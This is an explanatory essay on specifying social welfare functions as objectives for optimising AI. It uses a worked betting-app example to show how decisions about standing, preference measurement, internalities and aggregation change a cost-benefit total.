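# Specifying society's welfare for an optimising AI: whose losses count and how to add them up

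## Giving an AI a measure of society's welfare

Welfare economics studies which of several possible states of a society is best for the people living in it. Its main tool is the social welfare function, a rule that converts how well off each person is in an outcome into one score for the whole society. Economists use such rules to judge taxes, laws and public projects. The rules matter for AI because many AI systems work by searching for the action that scores highest on some measure. Such a system cannot act on an instruction to do what is best for society until somebody has decided how to score a society.

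Gambling is a useful test case for that decision. The same facts about who bets, who loses money and who profits can yield a net benefit or a net loss, depending on whose losses the measure counts and how it combines them.

### Why an optimiser needs a complete ranking

Utility is a number that stands for how good an outcome is for one person. Write x for an outcome (a town with a betting shop, say), U₁(x) for the first resident's utility in it, U₂(x) for the second's, and so on up to the last resident, n. A social welfare function then has the form

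W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* links this formula to Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson, economists who developed it in the 1930s and 1940s. The formula doesn't specify how W combines the utilities, so W could add them up or return only the lowest. Either way, outcome x is better than outcome y when x has the higher score.

The economist Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, describes AI as the construction of systems that maximise a single measurable objective, such as the clicks an advert brings in or the share of patients who survive. Because people want different things, almost every action such a system takes leaves winners and losers, and judging the system means weighing their gains and losses against each other. Kasy recommends using a social welfare function to do this. That choice excludes some views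 from the start, including the libertarian view that any outcome of voluntary exchange is just, whatever it does to people's welfare, so someone who holds that view about betting does not need the rest of the calculation.

A designer who assigns a number to every outcome has ranked every pair of outcomes, including pairs nobody has ever formed a view about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the two standard requirements for a ranking. It should be complete, so that for any two outcomes, one is better or they tie. It should also be transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A system could make any single decision using a ranking that doesn't meet both requirements, since it only has to find an option that no other option beats. But any two outcomes may one day be the only two available,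 and a system that must always act then needs a ranking of that pair.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that this is a real loss, because some pairs of options are neither equal nor possible to rank. Suppose a person prefers neither of two jobs. If the jobs were equally good, a small pay rise in one would make the person prefer it. Often the person still has no preference after the rise, which means the jobs are incommensurable. Engineers have two ways of handling several objectives, and on Wang's analysis neither can identify incommensurability. They can combine the objectives into one weighted sum, which assumes completeness. Or they can list the options that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another, and leave the choice to someone else.

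Wang's example of the second way is the allocation of donated livers in the United States. Researchers simulated hundreds of policies, each of which ranks patients automatically, for instance by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Choosing any one of these policies settles in advance how many deaths to accept for more regional fairness. The researchers could discard policies that did worse than another on every measure, but they left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

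The pressure towards completeness also comes from the data. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the people whose judgements developers use to align AI with human values must generally say which of two alternatives they prefer, without the option of answering that the two cannot be compared.

The Pareto principle ranks some outcomes without weighing one person's gains against another's losses. Under this principle, one outcome is better than another if no one is worse off and at least one person is better off. Few people object to it, but it rarely settles which policy is better, because most public policies hurt some group to benefit others.

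### The operator's goals and everyone else's

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two senses in which an AI system may be called aligned. A directly aligned system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to third parties. A socially aligned system pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects.

They illustrate the difference with a man called Mark, who builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. The model also increases political polarisation. The story has two versions, with the same software in both. In the first, the polarisation dismays Mark. Direct alignment has failed, because he left something he cared about out of the goal. In the second, he learns of the polarisation and carries on. The system has done what its operator wanted, and the failure is one of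 social alignment.

Polarisation in the second version is an externality, which is an effect on someone who took no part in the decision and whom nobody compensates or charges. A socially aligned system can still have externalities. Korinek and Balwit say that a system that creates a great deal of value and displaces some jobs may still be worth running, so long as the balance of good and bad effects is the one society would choose.

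An ideal case gives "what society would choose" a definite meaning. It assumes that society has complete preferences over every choice the system will face, and that society itself creates, operates and controls the system. Because society is then the operator, social alignment reduces to direct alignment. A perfectly altruistic operator could in theory do as well, but only while that person's picture of society's preferences is accurate, and becomes a dictator once it is not.

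Korinek and Balwit offer this as a benchmark, not a plan. People disagree, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no general method can combine their separate rankings into a complete and consistent social ranking without breaking at least one condition that seems mild. As a fallback, Korinek and Balwit propose a partial ordering. Members of a society may agree that A is better than both B and C, yet disagree about B and C. A socially aligned system would then never pick B or C over A, but society's ordering wouldn't settle the choice between B and C. Human rights work roughly this way, ruling out certain things and leaving many others open.

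If the partial ordering required unanimity, it would rank almost no options, so Korinek and Balwit allow near-universal agreement to count, for example on the desirability of saving lives. This lets the ordering rank more options, but nearly unanimous preferences can run in a circle, which unanimous ones cannot. Suppose there are 20 options arranged in a ring and 20 equal groups of people, each of which ranks the options clockwise from a different starting point. For each option, 95 per cent of people prefer it to the next one clockwise, so no option ranks highest. The case is contrived, but it shows that a threshold short of unanimity does not guarantee even a partial ordering.

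It is also unclear what a system should do when it reaches a gap. Korinek and Balwit think society will sometimes agree to leave the choice to the operator, as it does with the design of a new product. In other cases any choice will be contentious, and governance must settle the conflict. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) favours partially ordered or otherwise uncertain objectives for AI that makes high-stakes decisions about people's lives, but calls the question of how to act at a gap the largest difficulty with partial orderings. The system could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, look harder for a clearly better option, or treat the unranked options as equal. Eckersley finds none of these ideal. If a town must decide whether to license a betting company, for example, doing nothing amounts to refusing the licence.

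Larger groups also agree on less, so a partial ordering leaves the most options unranked for the AI systems that affect the most people. It therefore works better as a limit on what an AI may do than as a goal for it to maximise. An optimiser still has to choose among the unranked options, and it does so by a numerical score.

### Three decisions that designers cannot hand over

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) argues that designers can't avoid making ethical choices by having an AI take its ethics from society as a whole. The best-known proposal of this kind is "coherent extrapolated volition", under which a superintelligent AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Baum replies that society has many possible aggregate views, and that which one an AI arrives at depends on three decisions: standing (whose views count),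 measurement (how those views are identified) and aggregation (how they are combined). A designer who combines people's welfare instead of their ethical views faces the same three decisions.

Standing concerns who is included in the calculation. A self-driving car can go faster, which suits its occupants, or slower, which saves energy and suits almost everyone else. Baum cites a study in which energy use per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on how the car was programmed. When a car learns its driving style from its occupants, only they have standing, even if no one has stated that as a principle.

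Measurement means finding out what each person values. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that records her driving will register a preference for speed, while one that gives her a questionnaire will register a preference for saving energy. Both methods are easy to build, and either could arguably reflect her true view.

The last decision, aggregation, is how to combine the results. One person may hold that nobody should ever pollute heavily, and another that nobody should ever restrict how people drive. If neither will trade their principle off against anything, their views have infinite strength in opposite directions and no sum. A designer can cap the strengths, but this misrepresents both people. Even when views are moderate, adding them up requires comparing the strength of one person's view with another's, which is hard enough to need separate treatment.

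Baum argues that a designer can't leave all of this to the AI, because any process for working it out needs the three decisions before it can start. An AI that polls people on who should have standing must already have a list of people to poll, a way of reading their answers and a way of combining them. The designer's first choices need not be permanent, since a process can revise its own starting point, but people excluded at the start depend on those included to let them in. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

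Designers make these decisions even if they never think about welfare. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, show that machine learning's simplest goal, predicting correctly as often as possible, is itself a social welfare function. It equates each person's utility with whether the model gets that person right, and weights everyone equally. Chatbots are a similar case. Developers commonly train them on a pooled dataset of people's comparisons between pairs of answers. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, argue that this largely sidesteps the question of how to reconcile people who disagree. The pooled data still produce a single model, so training builds in some answer to that question.

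### The betting app

An invented example shows how these decisions change the total. Its figures are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and studies of real gambling come later. A town has 1,000 adults and a betting app. Bettors lose $290,000 a year in total, including $200,000 lost by the 20 heavy bettors. Running the app costs $140,000. Half of the remaining $150,000 goes to the town's treasury and half to the app's 10 owners, who live elsewhere.

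| Group | Number | Yearly income of each | Effect on each, per year | Starting count for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light bettors | 900 | $50,000 | Lose $100; would have paid $150 for the fun | +$45,000 |
| Heavy bettors | 20 | $40,000 | Lose $10,000; their spending implies a value to them of $11,000; free of error and loss of control they would value it at $4,000 | +$20,000 |
| Relatives of heavy bettors | 40 | $40,000 | Suffer harm worth $2,000 | Left out |
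| Other adults | 40 | $50,000 | None | $0 |
| Town treasury | – | – | Receives $75,000 in all | +$75,000 |
| Owners | 10 | $500,000 | Receive $7,500 | +$75,000 |
| **Total** | | | | **+$215,000** |

The Pareto principle doesn't settle whether the town should have the app, because the relatives are worse off with it and the light bettors are worse off without it. Requiring only near-universal agreement doesn't help much either. Suppose the town acts on anything that at least 95 per cent of its adults do not oppose, and that people oppose only what harms them. If only the relatives object, opposition is 4 per cent and the app goes ahead. If the heavy bettors would also object once free of error and loss of control, opposition reaches 6 per cent and the question stays open. The result therefore still depends on how the town decides to measure the heavy bettors' welfare.

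The starting count does give an answer. For the bettors it uses consumer surplus, which is what a buyer would have paid for something minus what they did pay: $50 for each light bettor and $1,000 for each heavy one. Adding the $150,000 that is left after costs gives

45,000 + 20,000 + 150,000 = +$215,000.

The same figure results from subtracting the $140,000 of running costs from the total value of the bettors' enjoyment to them, which is $355,000 on this reckoning. The money that passes from bettors to the treasury and the owners cancels out because it is a transfer and uses up no resources.

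An AI with this count as its objective would keep the app. Much practical cost-benefit analysis also sums what people are willing to pay, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it does so despite repeated criticism from specialists. In the town, this method involves several choices that can't be seen in the total. The count leaves out the relatives but includes owners who live elsewhere. It assumes that the heavy bettors' spending shows what betting is truly worth to them. It also gives every dollar the same weight, whether it belongs to someone on $40,000 a year or someone on $500,000. Each later section changes one choice, keeps the facts in the table the same, and recalculates the $215,000 total.

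## Deciding whose gains and losses count

Whether the $215,000 total should leave out the relatives and include the absent owners is a question of standing. Whittington and MacRae (1986) introduced the term to cost-benefit analysis in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, by analogy with a person's right to bring a case to court. Their problem cases were foreigners, illegal immigrants, foetuses and criminals. They also noted that some people take part in the decision itself, while others only have their preferences counted. For those who can't express preferences, an analyst can count their welfare directly, or someone they did not choose can represent them.

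### Whether a thief's gain counts

*Should Offenders' Gains Be Counted?* (Miceli, 2021) traces the argument over criminals' gains to the economist Gary Becker, whose 1968 model of crime measures the harm of an offence as the victim's loss minus the offender's gain. If a thief takes a bicycle worth $300 to its owner and $100 to the thief, the harm on Becker's measure is $200. George Stigler objected in 1970 that society places no positive value on what people get out of murder, rape or arson. If theft belongs with these, the harm is the full $300. Economists who keep Becker's measure usually reply that leaving out the gain would only justify more enforcement or harsher penalties. But if the thief valued the bicycle at $400, Becker's measure would count the theft as a $100 net gain.

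Leaving out a wrongdoer's gain also causes a problem. As Miceli reports, David Friedman argues that an analyst who starts by sorting people into the deserving and the undeserving has assumed the conclusion, because if benefits to bad people don't count, any rule against them comes out as efficient.

Zerbe (2023), in *The Assignment of Rights under Economic or Legal Uncertainty*, uses legal rights to decide whose gains and losses count. A thief's gain counts as zero because the thief has no right to the goods, except where the law against theft is itself in question. Slavery shows why the exception matters. Zerbe holds that slave owners in the American South would have demanded very large compensation for giving up their status. If that sum was more than other people would have paid for abolition, abolition passes a cost-benefit test only when the enslaved people are counted. But counting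 them assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

The same exception often applies to gambling policy. A town deciding whether to license a betting company is deciding what will be legal, so it cannot use the law to decide whether the company's profit counts.

### People outside the border

Whittington and MacRae thought disputes between nations were the hardest cases, and gave no rule for them. Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, looked for an answer in the values underlying cost-benefit analysis and found no justification for ignoring effects across a border. Whittington and MacRae replied by asking how far beyond the border effects should count. Zerbe (1991), in *Comment*, treated standing as a matter of rights and recommended calculating separate totals where those rights are unclear. Dobes (2017), in *A Cross-Border Perspective on 'Standing' in Cost-Benefit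 Analysis*, recounts the exchange and objects that a decision-maker given two totals still wouldn't know which to accept. Separate totals wouldn't help an AI with a single objective either, since somebody would still have to choose which total to use.

The usual argument for counting only domestic benefits is that a policy should be justified by its benefits to the people who bear its costs. Gayer and Viscusi (2016), in *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Policy Benefits*, describe counting only domestic benefits as standard practice in US agencies. When a state cleans up a river, people downstream in the next state also gain, and the federal government can pay the first state to take that into account. No foreign government pays the United States to cut its carbon emissions, so on this view the benefits to foreigners aren't counted. An American's concern for foreigners still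 counts, as one of her own preferences.

This choice greatly affects estimates of the damage from carbon emissions. The social cost of carbon is the damage, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The Mercatus Center's *Why Conservatives and Libertarians Should Think Globally About Environmental Policy* cites an estimate that damage inside the United States is only 7 to 23 per cent of the worldwide figure. US governments have switched between domestic and worldwide figures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used domestic figures of $1 to $8 a ton in a 2019 rule on power plants. In 2023 it put the worldwide damage from a ton emitted in 2030 at $140 to $380. Counting damage worldwide explains only part of that increase, because the EPA also lowered the discount rate, the yearly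 percentage by which analysts reduce future damage to get its value today.

More recent work has raised the domestic figure. Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues (2025), most of whom are EPA economists writing in their own names, estimate in *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* that a ton emitted in 2030 would do $46 to $99 of damage in the US. Lost economic output accounts for $10 to $65 of this, and deaths linked to temperature and wildfire smoke account for the rest. The estimate leaves out many other kinds of damage, including most harm to ecosystems. Even a government that counts only its own residents would therefore have a substantial cost to weigh.

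Current US guidance mostly avoids weighing climate losses. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, Clark (2025), as acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies to consider only domestic effects unless the law requires more. Even where court rulings oblige an agency to quantify emissions, the guidance tells it not to put a dollar value on their effects, because Clark considers the uncertainties too great. A harm with no dollar value adds nothing to a total in dollars, so the total leaves out Americans' climate losses as well as everyone else's.

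Supporters of worldwide counting reply that damage abroad also affects Americans, and that other countries may cut their emissions if the United States does. Opponents doubt that other countries would fully reciprocate. Both arguments are about what is good for Americans, and neither requires the view that a foreigner's loss matters in itself, which was Trumbull's point.

### Relatives and absent owners

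In the betting app example, the relatives have a strong claim to be counted. They live in the town, they placed no bets, and nobody compensates them. Each of the 40 suffers harm worth $2,000, so counting them subtracts $80,000 and lowers the total to +$135,000.

Counting relatives' losses raises two problems, though neither justifies setting those losses at zero. The first is double counting. If the $2,000 were a relative's share of the $10,000 that a heavy bettor loses, subtracting it would count the same money twice, so it must represent a further loss, such as distress or a bill that the relative must now pay alone. The second is deciding whom to include, since friends, employers and creditors may suffer too. The example assumes two relatives for each heavy bettor, but a real study would have to find out who is affected.

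Leaving out the owners subtracts another $75,000, because their profit then counts as money leaving the town instead of offsetting part of the bettors' losses.

| Who counts | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bettors, treasury and owners | Starting count | +$215,000 |
| The same, plus relatives | 215,000 − 80,000 | +$135,000 |
| Bettors, treasury and relatives, without the owners | 135,000 − 75,000 | +$60,000 |

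Gayer and Viscusi's reasoning supports leaving the owners out, because the town's residents bear the losses and the decision belongs to them. But the owners' $75,000 profit is as real as anyone else's gain, and a national regulator would count it if the owners lived in the same country. The residence rule can also exclude people who are harmed. If the relatives lived just outside the town, their $80,000 loss would be left out along with the owners' profit, and the total would be +$140,000.

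A compromise is to give outsiders a reduced weight. Dobes mentions anecdotal reports that analysts in New South Wales count the benefits of people without standing at 40 per cent. Applying that weight to the owners adds back $30,000 and gives +$90,000. Dobes considers such weights arbitrary, and there is no obvious reason to choose 40 per cent over 30.

### Those who cannot speak for themselves

Some of those with the most at stake cannot say what they want. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's population is under 15, though leaving children out may do limited harm as long as their parents are counted. People not yet born have less protection. The economist Stephen Marglin held in 1963 that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members, which means that future people matter only as far as living people care about them. Baum worries that living people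 typically care less about later generations than about their own, even though future people could far outnumber them because the Earth should stay habitable for roughly a few billion years.

When analysts do count future harm, its weight depends heavily on the discount rate. At a constant 2.5 per cent a year, a dollar of damage a century from now counts as about 8 cents today. At 1.5 per cent it counts as about 23 cents. The same two rates correspond to the ends of the EPA's range, $140 and $380. Discounting need not mean that later people matter less, since they may be richer and so lose less welfare from losing a dollar. But whatever the reason for discounting, a given rate reduces the weight of their losses in the total by the same amount.

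It is hard to decide whether animals' welfare should count, and also hard to measure it. Researchers can watch a cow's behaviour or scan its brain, but they have to guess what the results mean, so a human is still judging on the cow's behalf. Baum considers robots that manage livestock. If they learn their values only from people, they may continue the cruelty of factory farming or make it worse. Robots that also learned from the animals might treat them better but produce less meat, and in an extreme case might conclude that they should set the animals free.

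People disagree about whether an AI could have standing. Baum cites a proposal by the legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard to grant legal standing to any AI with complex interaction skills, self-consciousness and the ability to pursue group benefits. Denying standing to a being that meets the tests people apply to themselves would conflict with the principle of equality. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues instead that nobody should build machines that merit standing, which might mean giving up some of the most capable ones. Software is easy to copy, so AIs that counted equally with humans could outweigh all of them, and anyone who wanted more weight in the total could make more AIs. Yet denying a group standing only because it would outvote everyone else resembles apartheid South Africa, where a white minority denied the black majority the vote.

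### Which of a person's preferences count

Giving someone standing doesn't settle which of their preferences to include. Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, treat the two questions separately, and their difficult cases include goods that express "moral sentiments". Such preferences are difficult because they are about how other people live.

Malicious preferences are the clearest candidates for exclusion. Suppose 100 people would each pay $10 to watch a stranger's humiliation, which costs the stranger $500. Adding everything up gives a net gain of $500, and a larger crowd would increase it. The economist John Harsanyi, who defended a utilitarian ethics based on preferences, refused to include sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued in a 1977 essay that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person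 cannot require helping that person to hurt another. Under this rule, the spectators' other gains and losses still count, but their enjoyment of the humiliation does not, which leaves a net loss of $500.

The political theorist Robert Goodin argued more broadly, in a 1986 essay called "Laundering Preferences", that the reasons for respecting people's preferences are themselves reasons to filter some of them out. He also distinguished filtering what goes into the calculation from blocking certain results afterwards, as rights do. A designer could likewise remove the spectators' pleasure from an AI's objective, or leave it in and forbid the AI to humiliate anyone. The second method protects the stranger, but the pleasure still affects every choice that the ban doesn't cover.

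In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) applies a stricter filter, under which satisfying a preference makes a person better off only if the person would still hold it when rational, well informed and self-interested. The self-interest condition excludes malicious preferences, but also most altruistic ones.

Friedman's complaint about sorting people also applies to sorting preferences, because whoever designs the filter can build in their own morality. Zerbe, who denies standing to envy and jealousy because society widely disapproves of them, warns that it would be chaotic and hubristic for each analyst to apply a personal moral code. But relying on social disapproval lets the majority decide which preferences count. In a town where most people thought betting shameful, the same test could exclude the bettors' enjoyment, which is the app's main benefit, from the calculation.

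Having no filter isn't neutral either, since it treats the spectators' pleasure as a good like any other. The best response to the objection is probably a narrow filter based on what a preference consists of rather than whether it is respectable. Miceli quotes a distinction of this kind from the economist Steven Shavell, who separates enjoyment of a victim's loss from benefits such as arriving somewhere on time. A designer still needs a moral reason to exclude such enjoyment, but doesn't have to judge whether betting, drinking or driving fast is worthwhile.

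People who are offended that others gamble are a harder case. Most of them wish the bettors no harm, and some want to protect them, so a rule that excludes malicious preferences would still count theirs. *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* argues that people suffer a real loss of welfare when others compromise their moral values, and that regulators are wrong to ignore it. If that is right, a fairly small group could decide the matter. Suppose the 40 adults in the example who are not otherwise affected by the app would each pay $1,500 a year to live in a town without betting. Their offence would come to $60,000, exactly cancelling the total that includes relatives and excludes owners.

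The main argument against counting offence is that it makes one person's freedom depend on how strongly others dislike what that person does. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting "external" preferences, meaning preferences about what other people should have or do, because counting them can deny those people equal treatment. A filter that kept only self-interested preferences would remove all external ones, but these include an American's concern for foreigners and a voter's concern for animals. Where foreigners and animals have no standing of their own, their interests enter the total only through those concerns. The filter might also exclude part of the relatives' loss. If half of each relative's $2,000 were worry about the bettor, a strict filter would cut their counted loss from $80,000 to $40,000.

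It seems better to give standing directly to those who are affected, and to leave out offence at what others do. A gambler's relative who has to cover the rent alone is worse off whatever they think of gambling, whereas an offended neighbour is worse off only because of their opinion of it. Worry and the shame of a relative who disapproves of gambling fall between these two cases, so a designer would have to decide whether to count them.

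An AI may also be unable to tell what people would enjoy from what they think is right. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a developer who asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Most say yes, which shows what they would enjoy but not what they would think right once they considered the copyright holders. A survey on whether the town's residents want the app would mix the two kinds of answer unless it had a separate question for each.

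### Leaving people out by accident

Many people have no standing in a calculation even though nobody decided to exclude them. In a weighted sum,

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

having no data on a person's utility has the same effect as setting that person's weight to zero. Suppose an AI learns about the betting app from its customer records and the company's accounts. It will find 920 bettors, a payment to the treasury and a profit. The relatives have no accounts with the app, so the AI arrives at +$215,000 without anyone having argued that they don't matter. Baum's self-driving car left out everyone but its occupants in the same way.

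Official analyses also have gaps, some of them deliberate. The EPA estimated in 2026 that repealing greenhouse gas standards for vehicles would make Americans better off by up to $1 trillion over 25 years. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* puts the loss from repealing the standards for cars and other light vehicles at $700 billion or more through 2050. The EPA had left out the costs of climate change and of dirtier local air, and had counted only the first two and a half years of drivers' fuel savings. The limit on fuel savings affects how the analysis values benefits to drivers, whom it already counts, while leaving out local air pollution gives no weight to the harm to people who breathe it, whether or not they own a car.

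Collecting more data doesn't help if it comes from the wrong people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most people rating an AI's answers don't notice certain kinds of discrimination, such as antisemitic tropes, a system trained on their ratings will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest choosing raters from the people the harm affects most, who also tend to know more about it. For the betting app, that would mean asking the relatives.

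The designer has to know that such a group exists before asking it anything. Dobes quotes a European Commission guide that tells analysts to describe every public and private body a project affects. The guide's example is a high-speed railway between two cities, where communities along the line may suffer the environmental damage while people in the cities get the benefits. A similar list for the betting app would include the relatives even before anyone had put a figure on how the app affects them.

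## Deciding what counts as a gain or a loss

Counting the relatives lowered the betting app's total to +$135,000, but that total still includes a gain of $1,000 a year for each heavy bettor. The only evidence of this gain is what the bettors spend. Whether the gain should count depends on what makes a person better off and how well people's choices show it.

### Three accounts of an evening's betting

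Suppose a woman spends an evening betting on football, enjoys it, loses $100, and wishes the next morning that she hadn't. Philosophers commonly sort theories of well-being into three types that Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and whether her evening counts as a gain or a loss depends on which type we use.

For a hedonist, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. The evening's fun counts in full, and the morning's regret and any later discomfort from being $100 short count against it. If the fun was greater, the evening was good for her, even if she now denies it. The standard objection comes from Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give someone pleasant experiences for life. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel. Betting raises a similar worry, because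 some of the pleasure may depend on a false hope. In a survey cited in *Australia's Gambling Industries* (1999), a report by the Australian government's Productivity Commission, 59 per cent of gamblers gave the dream of winning as a reason for gambling.

On the second account, people are better off when they get what they want. The woman wanted to bet in the evening but by morning wished she hadn't, so the account needs a rule for choosing between these preferences. A common rule, which Adler's filter includes, is to use the preferences she would have if she were well informed and thinking clearly. But if she fully grasped the odds, she might lose the hope of winning and much of the fun with it. It is unclear whether her informed preferences should give weight to a pleasure that the information would destroy.

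The third account lists things that are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, such as friendship, knowledge and health. On this view, an evening of betting alone on her phone adds little to a woman's welfare, and the same evening with friends might add more, whether or not she regrets it. But somebody has to write the list, and a person may get nothing out of an item on it.

Depending on the account, measuring welfare requires reports of how people feel, records of what they choose, or checks on their health and friendships. For moderate gamblers, the first two kinds of data seem to agree. *An Economic and Social Review of Gambling in Great Britain* (Forrest, 2013) finds evidence of considerable benefits to responsible gamblers, both in consumer surplus and in their answers to a question about well-being. Problem gamblers appear to make consistently flawed decisions, so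 their choices are a poor guide to their welfare. Economists still rely mainly on choices, partly because they can add up spending in dollars.

### From spending to consumer surplus

Willingness to pay is the most that someone would give up to have something. Suppose each light bettor in the town uses the app on four evenings a year and loses $25 an evening on average. That average loss is the price of an evening, because she gets part of her stakes back as winnings. She would pay up to $50 for the first evening, $40 for the second, $35 for the third and $25 for the fourth. A fifth would be worth less than $25 to her, so she stops at four. The four evenings are worth $150 to her and cost $100, which leaves a consumer surplus of $50.

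An analyst can't see the $50 or the $40, only that she bet on four evenings at $25 each. Estimating the rest requires knowing how much less people would bet if the price went up. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, then

consumer surplus = spending ÷ (2 × elasticity),

where elasticity is the percentage fall in betting when the price rises by 1 per cent. With spending of $100 and an elasticity of 1, the surplus is again $50. The Productivity Commission found the evidence on gamblers' response to price so poor that it used a range of values.

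Under this formula, the less people respond to price, the larger their estimated surplus. Someone who can't stop betting may hardly respond at all, so their loss of control would look in the data like a strong taste for betting. In the example, a surplus of $1,000 on spending of $10,000 implies an elasticity of 5, which means the heavy bettors are very responsive to price. If the elasticity were 0.5, each heavy bettor's surplus would be $10,000, and the town's total would rise by $180,000.

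### Costs that bettors leave out

An internality is a cost that people impose on themselves and leave out of their own decision, through error or weak self-control. It enters the sum as a subtraction:

corrected gain = face-value gain − ignored costs.

In *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025) model two sources of ignored costs. Bettors may be too optimistic about their returns, or they may bet more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance. Participants in their experiment expected on average to break even, but lost 7.5 cents for every dollar they staked. Suppose someone who expects to break even stakes $1,000 over a season and gets fun worth $40 to her. She sees a gain of $40 and ignores a cost of $75, so her corrected gain is −$35. If the fun had been worth $90, she would have made the same mistake and still come out $15 ahead.

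Losing money is therefore not enough to create an internality. The light bettors know roughly what they lose and think the fun is worth it, so their surplus needs no correction. The heavy bettors each ignore $7,000, the gap between the $11,000 that their spending implies and their informed value of $4,000. This gives

1,000 − 7,000 = −$6,000 each.

For all 20 of them, a gain of $20,000 becomes a loss of $120,000, and the town's total falls from +$135,000 to −$5,000.

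The total would be zero if the informed value were $4,250, so its sign depends on a number that nobody can observe directly. The Productivity Commission assumed that problem gamblers, without their problem, would spend as much as regular recreational gamblers and get similar satisfaction. If the town's heavy bettors were credited with only the $150 of enjoyment that a light bettor gets, the total would fall to −$82,000. The Commission called its assumption generous compared with American studies. One of these, the National Research Council's *Pathological Gambling* (1999), found no empirical support for any benefit from pathological gambling, though few researchers had done careful cost-benefit work.

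### Heavy gambling as a rational choice

One theory implies that the heavy bettors need no correction at all. In 1988 Gary Becker, the economist who counted thieves' gains, and Kevin Murphy published a model in which an addict carries out a sensible plan. Applied to gambling, a person's utility in each period depends on how much they gamble now (c), what else they consume, and a stock of past gambling (S). The stock fades at a rate d and grows with each new bet:

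next period's S = (1 − d) × S + c.

A larger stock makes the gambler worse off overall but also increases the satisfaction from gambling a little more now. The gambler foresees both effects and chooses the plan with the highest total utility over a lifetime, giving later years less weight. Addiction develops when the pull of past gambling is strong compared with the future harm, and it is more likely in people who give the future little weight.

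The model predicts that people who expect the price of an addictive good to rise next year will cut back this year, because the habit will cost more to keep up. Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman found support for this in American cigarette sales. The model also allows for unhappy addicts. A divorce or the loss of a job might lead someone to start gambling heavily, and Becker and Murphy think that person could be even unhappier without gambling. If they are right about the town's heavy bettors, the ignored cost is zero and the total stays at +$135,000. Only the harm to relatives would then give the town a reason to step in.

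The cigarette evidence doesn't settle the matter, because smokers who plan ahead but give too much weight to the present would also react to future prices, as Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi showed in 2001. These smokers impose internalities on themselves, so the same sales figures also fit a model in which their choices need correcting.

People's attempts to stop are harder to explain with Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction. The gambling industry used the theory to argue that gamblers had made informed choices and needed no special protection. The Productivity Commission rejected this argument, partly because problem gamblers' accounts of their experience don't match the theory and some ask venues to bar them. In Becker and Murphy's model, a person's later choices follow the plan they would make today, so being barred can only remove options. Someone who asks a casino to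 refuse them entry expects to break their plan, which the model doesn't allow for.

The theory also requires people to know what gambling costs them. On one popular Australian machine, a player would need 6.7 million button presses and nearly $330,000 for an even chance of getting the top combination. Players can have a fair idea of what an evening costs without knowing that, but many don't seem to have one. In a national household survey in 1993–94, Australians reported only about a quarter of what they had spent on gambling, though some of the gap may be due to people hiding their spending rather than not knowing it.

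Athanasios Orphanides and David Zervos published a revised version of the theory in 1995 that allows for regret. People don't know in advance how easily they become addicted, so they try gambling and find out. Those who are susceptible may be hooked by the time they learn it. They regret starting, although it was a reasonable risk given what they knew. This version explains regret better than the original, but it doesn't explain why someone would keep misjudging their losses.

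Economists remain divided about gambling as a whole. In *Social costs of gambling* (2016), a poll of the Economic Society of Australia's National Economic Panel, nine of 28 economists agreed that the social costs of gambling exceed the benefits, nine disagreed and ten were uncertain. David Butler, who was uncertain, said he did not find the theory of rational addiction a particularly useful guide for policy. Uwe Dulleck, also uncertain, doubted that the choices of the worst-affected gamblers show they gain any welfare from gambling. Rodney Maddock, who disagreed, wanted great care before anyone overrides individual choices.

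### The charge of paternalism

Maddock's worry applies to any use of informed value. ACIL Consulting's *Australia's Gambling Industries* (1999), a submission that six gambling operators paid for, starts from the principle that individuals are generally best placed to decide what to do and how much of it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likewise describes gambling as voluntary, harmless fun for the vast majority of people. Part of the objection is that an outsider knows less than the bettor about what an evening of betting is worth. An analyst who thought betting worthless could put the heavy bettors' informed value at zero and report a total of −$85,000. The other part is that even an outsider who was right might lack the authority to substitute their judgement for the bettor's.

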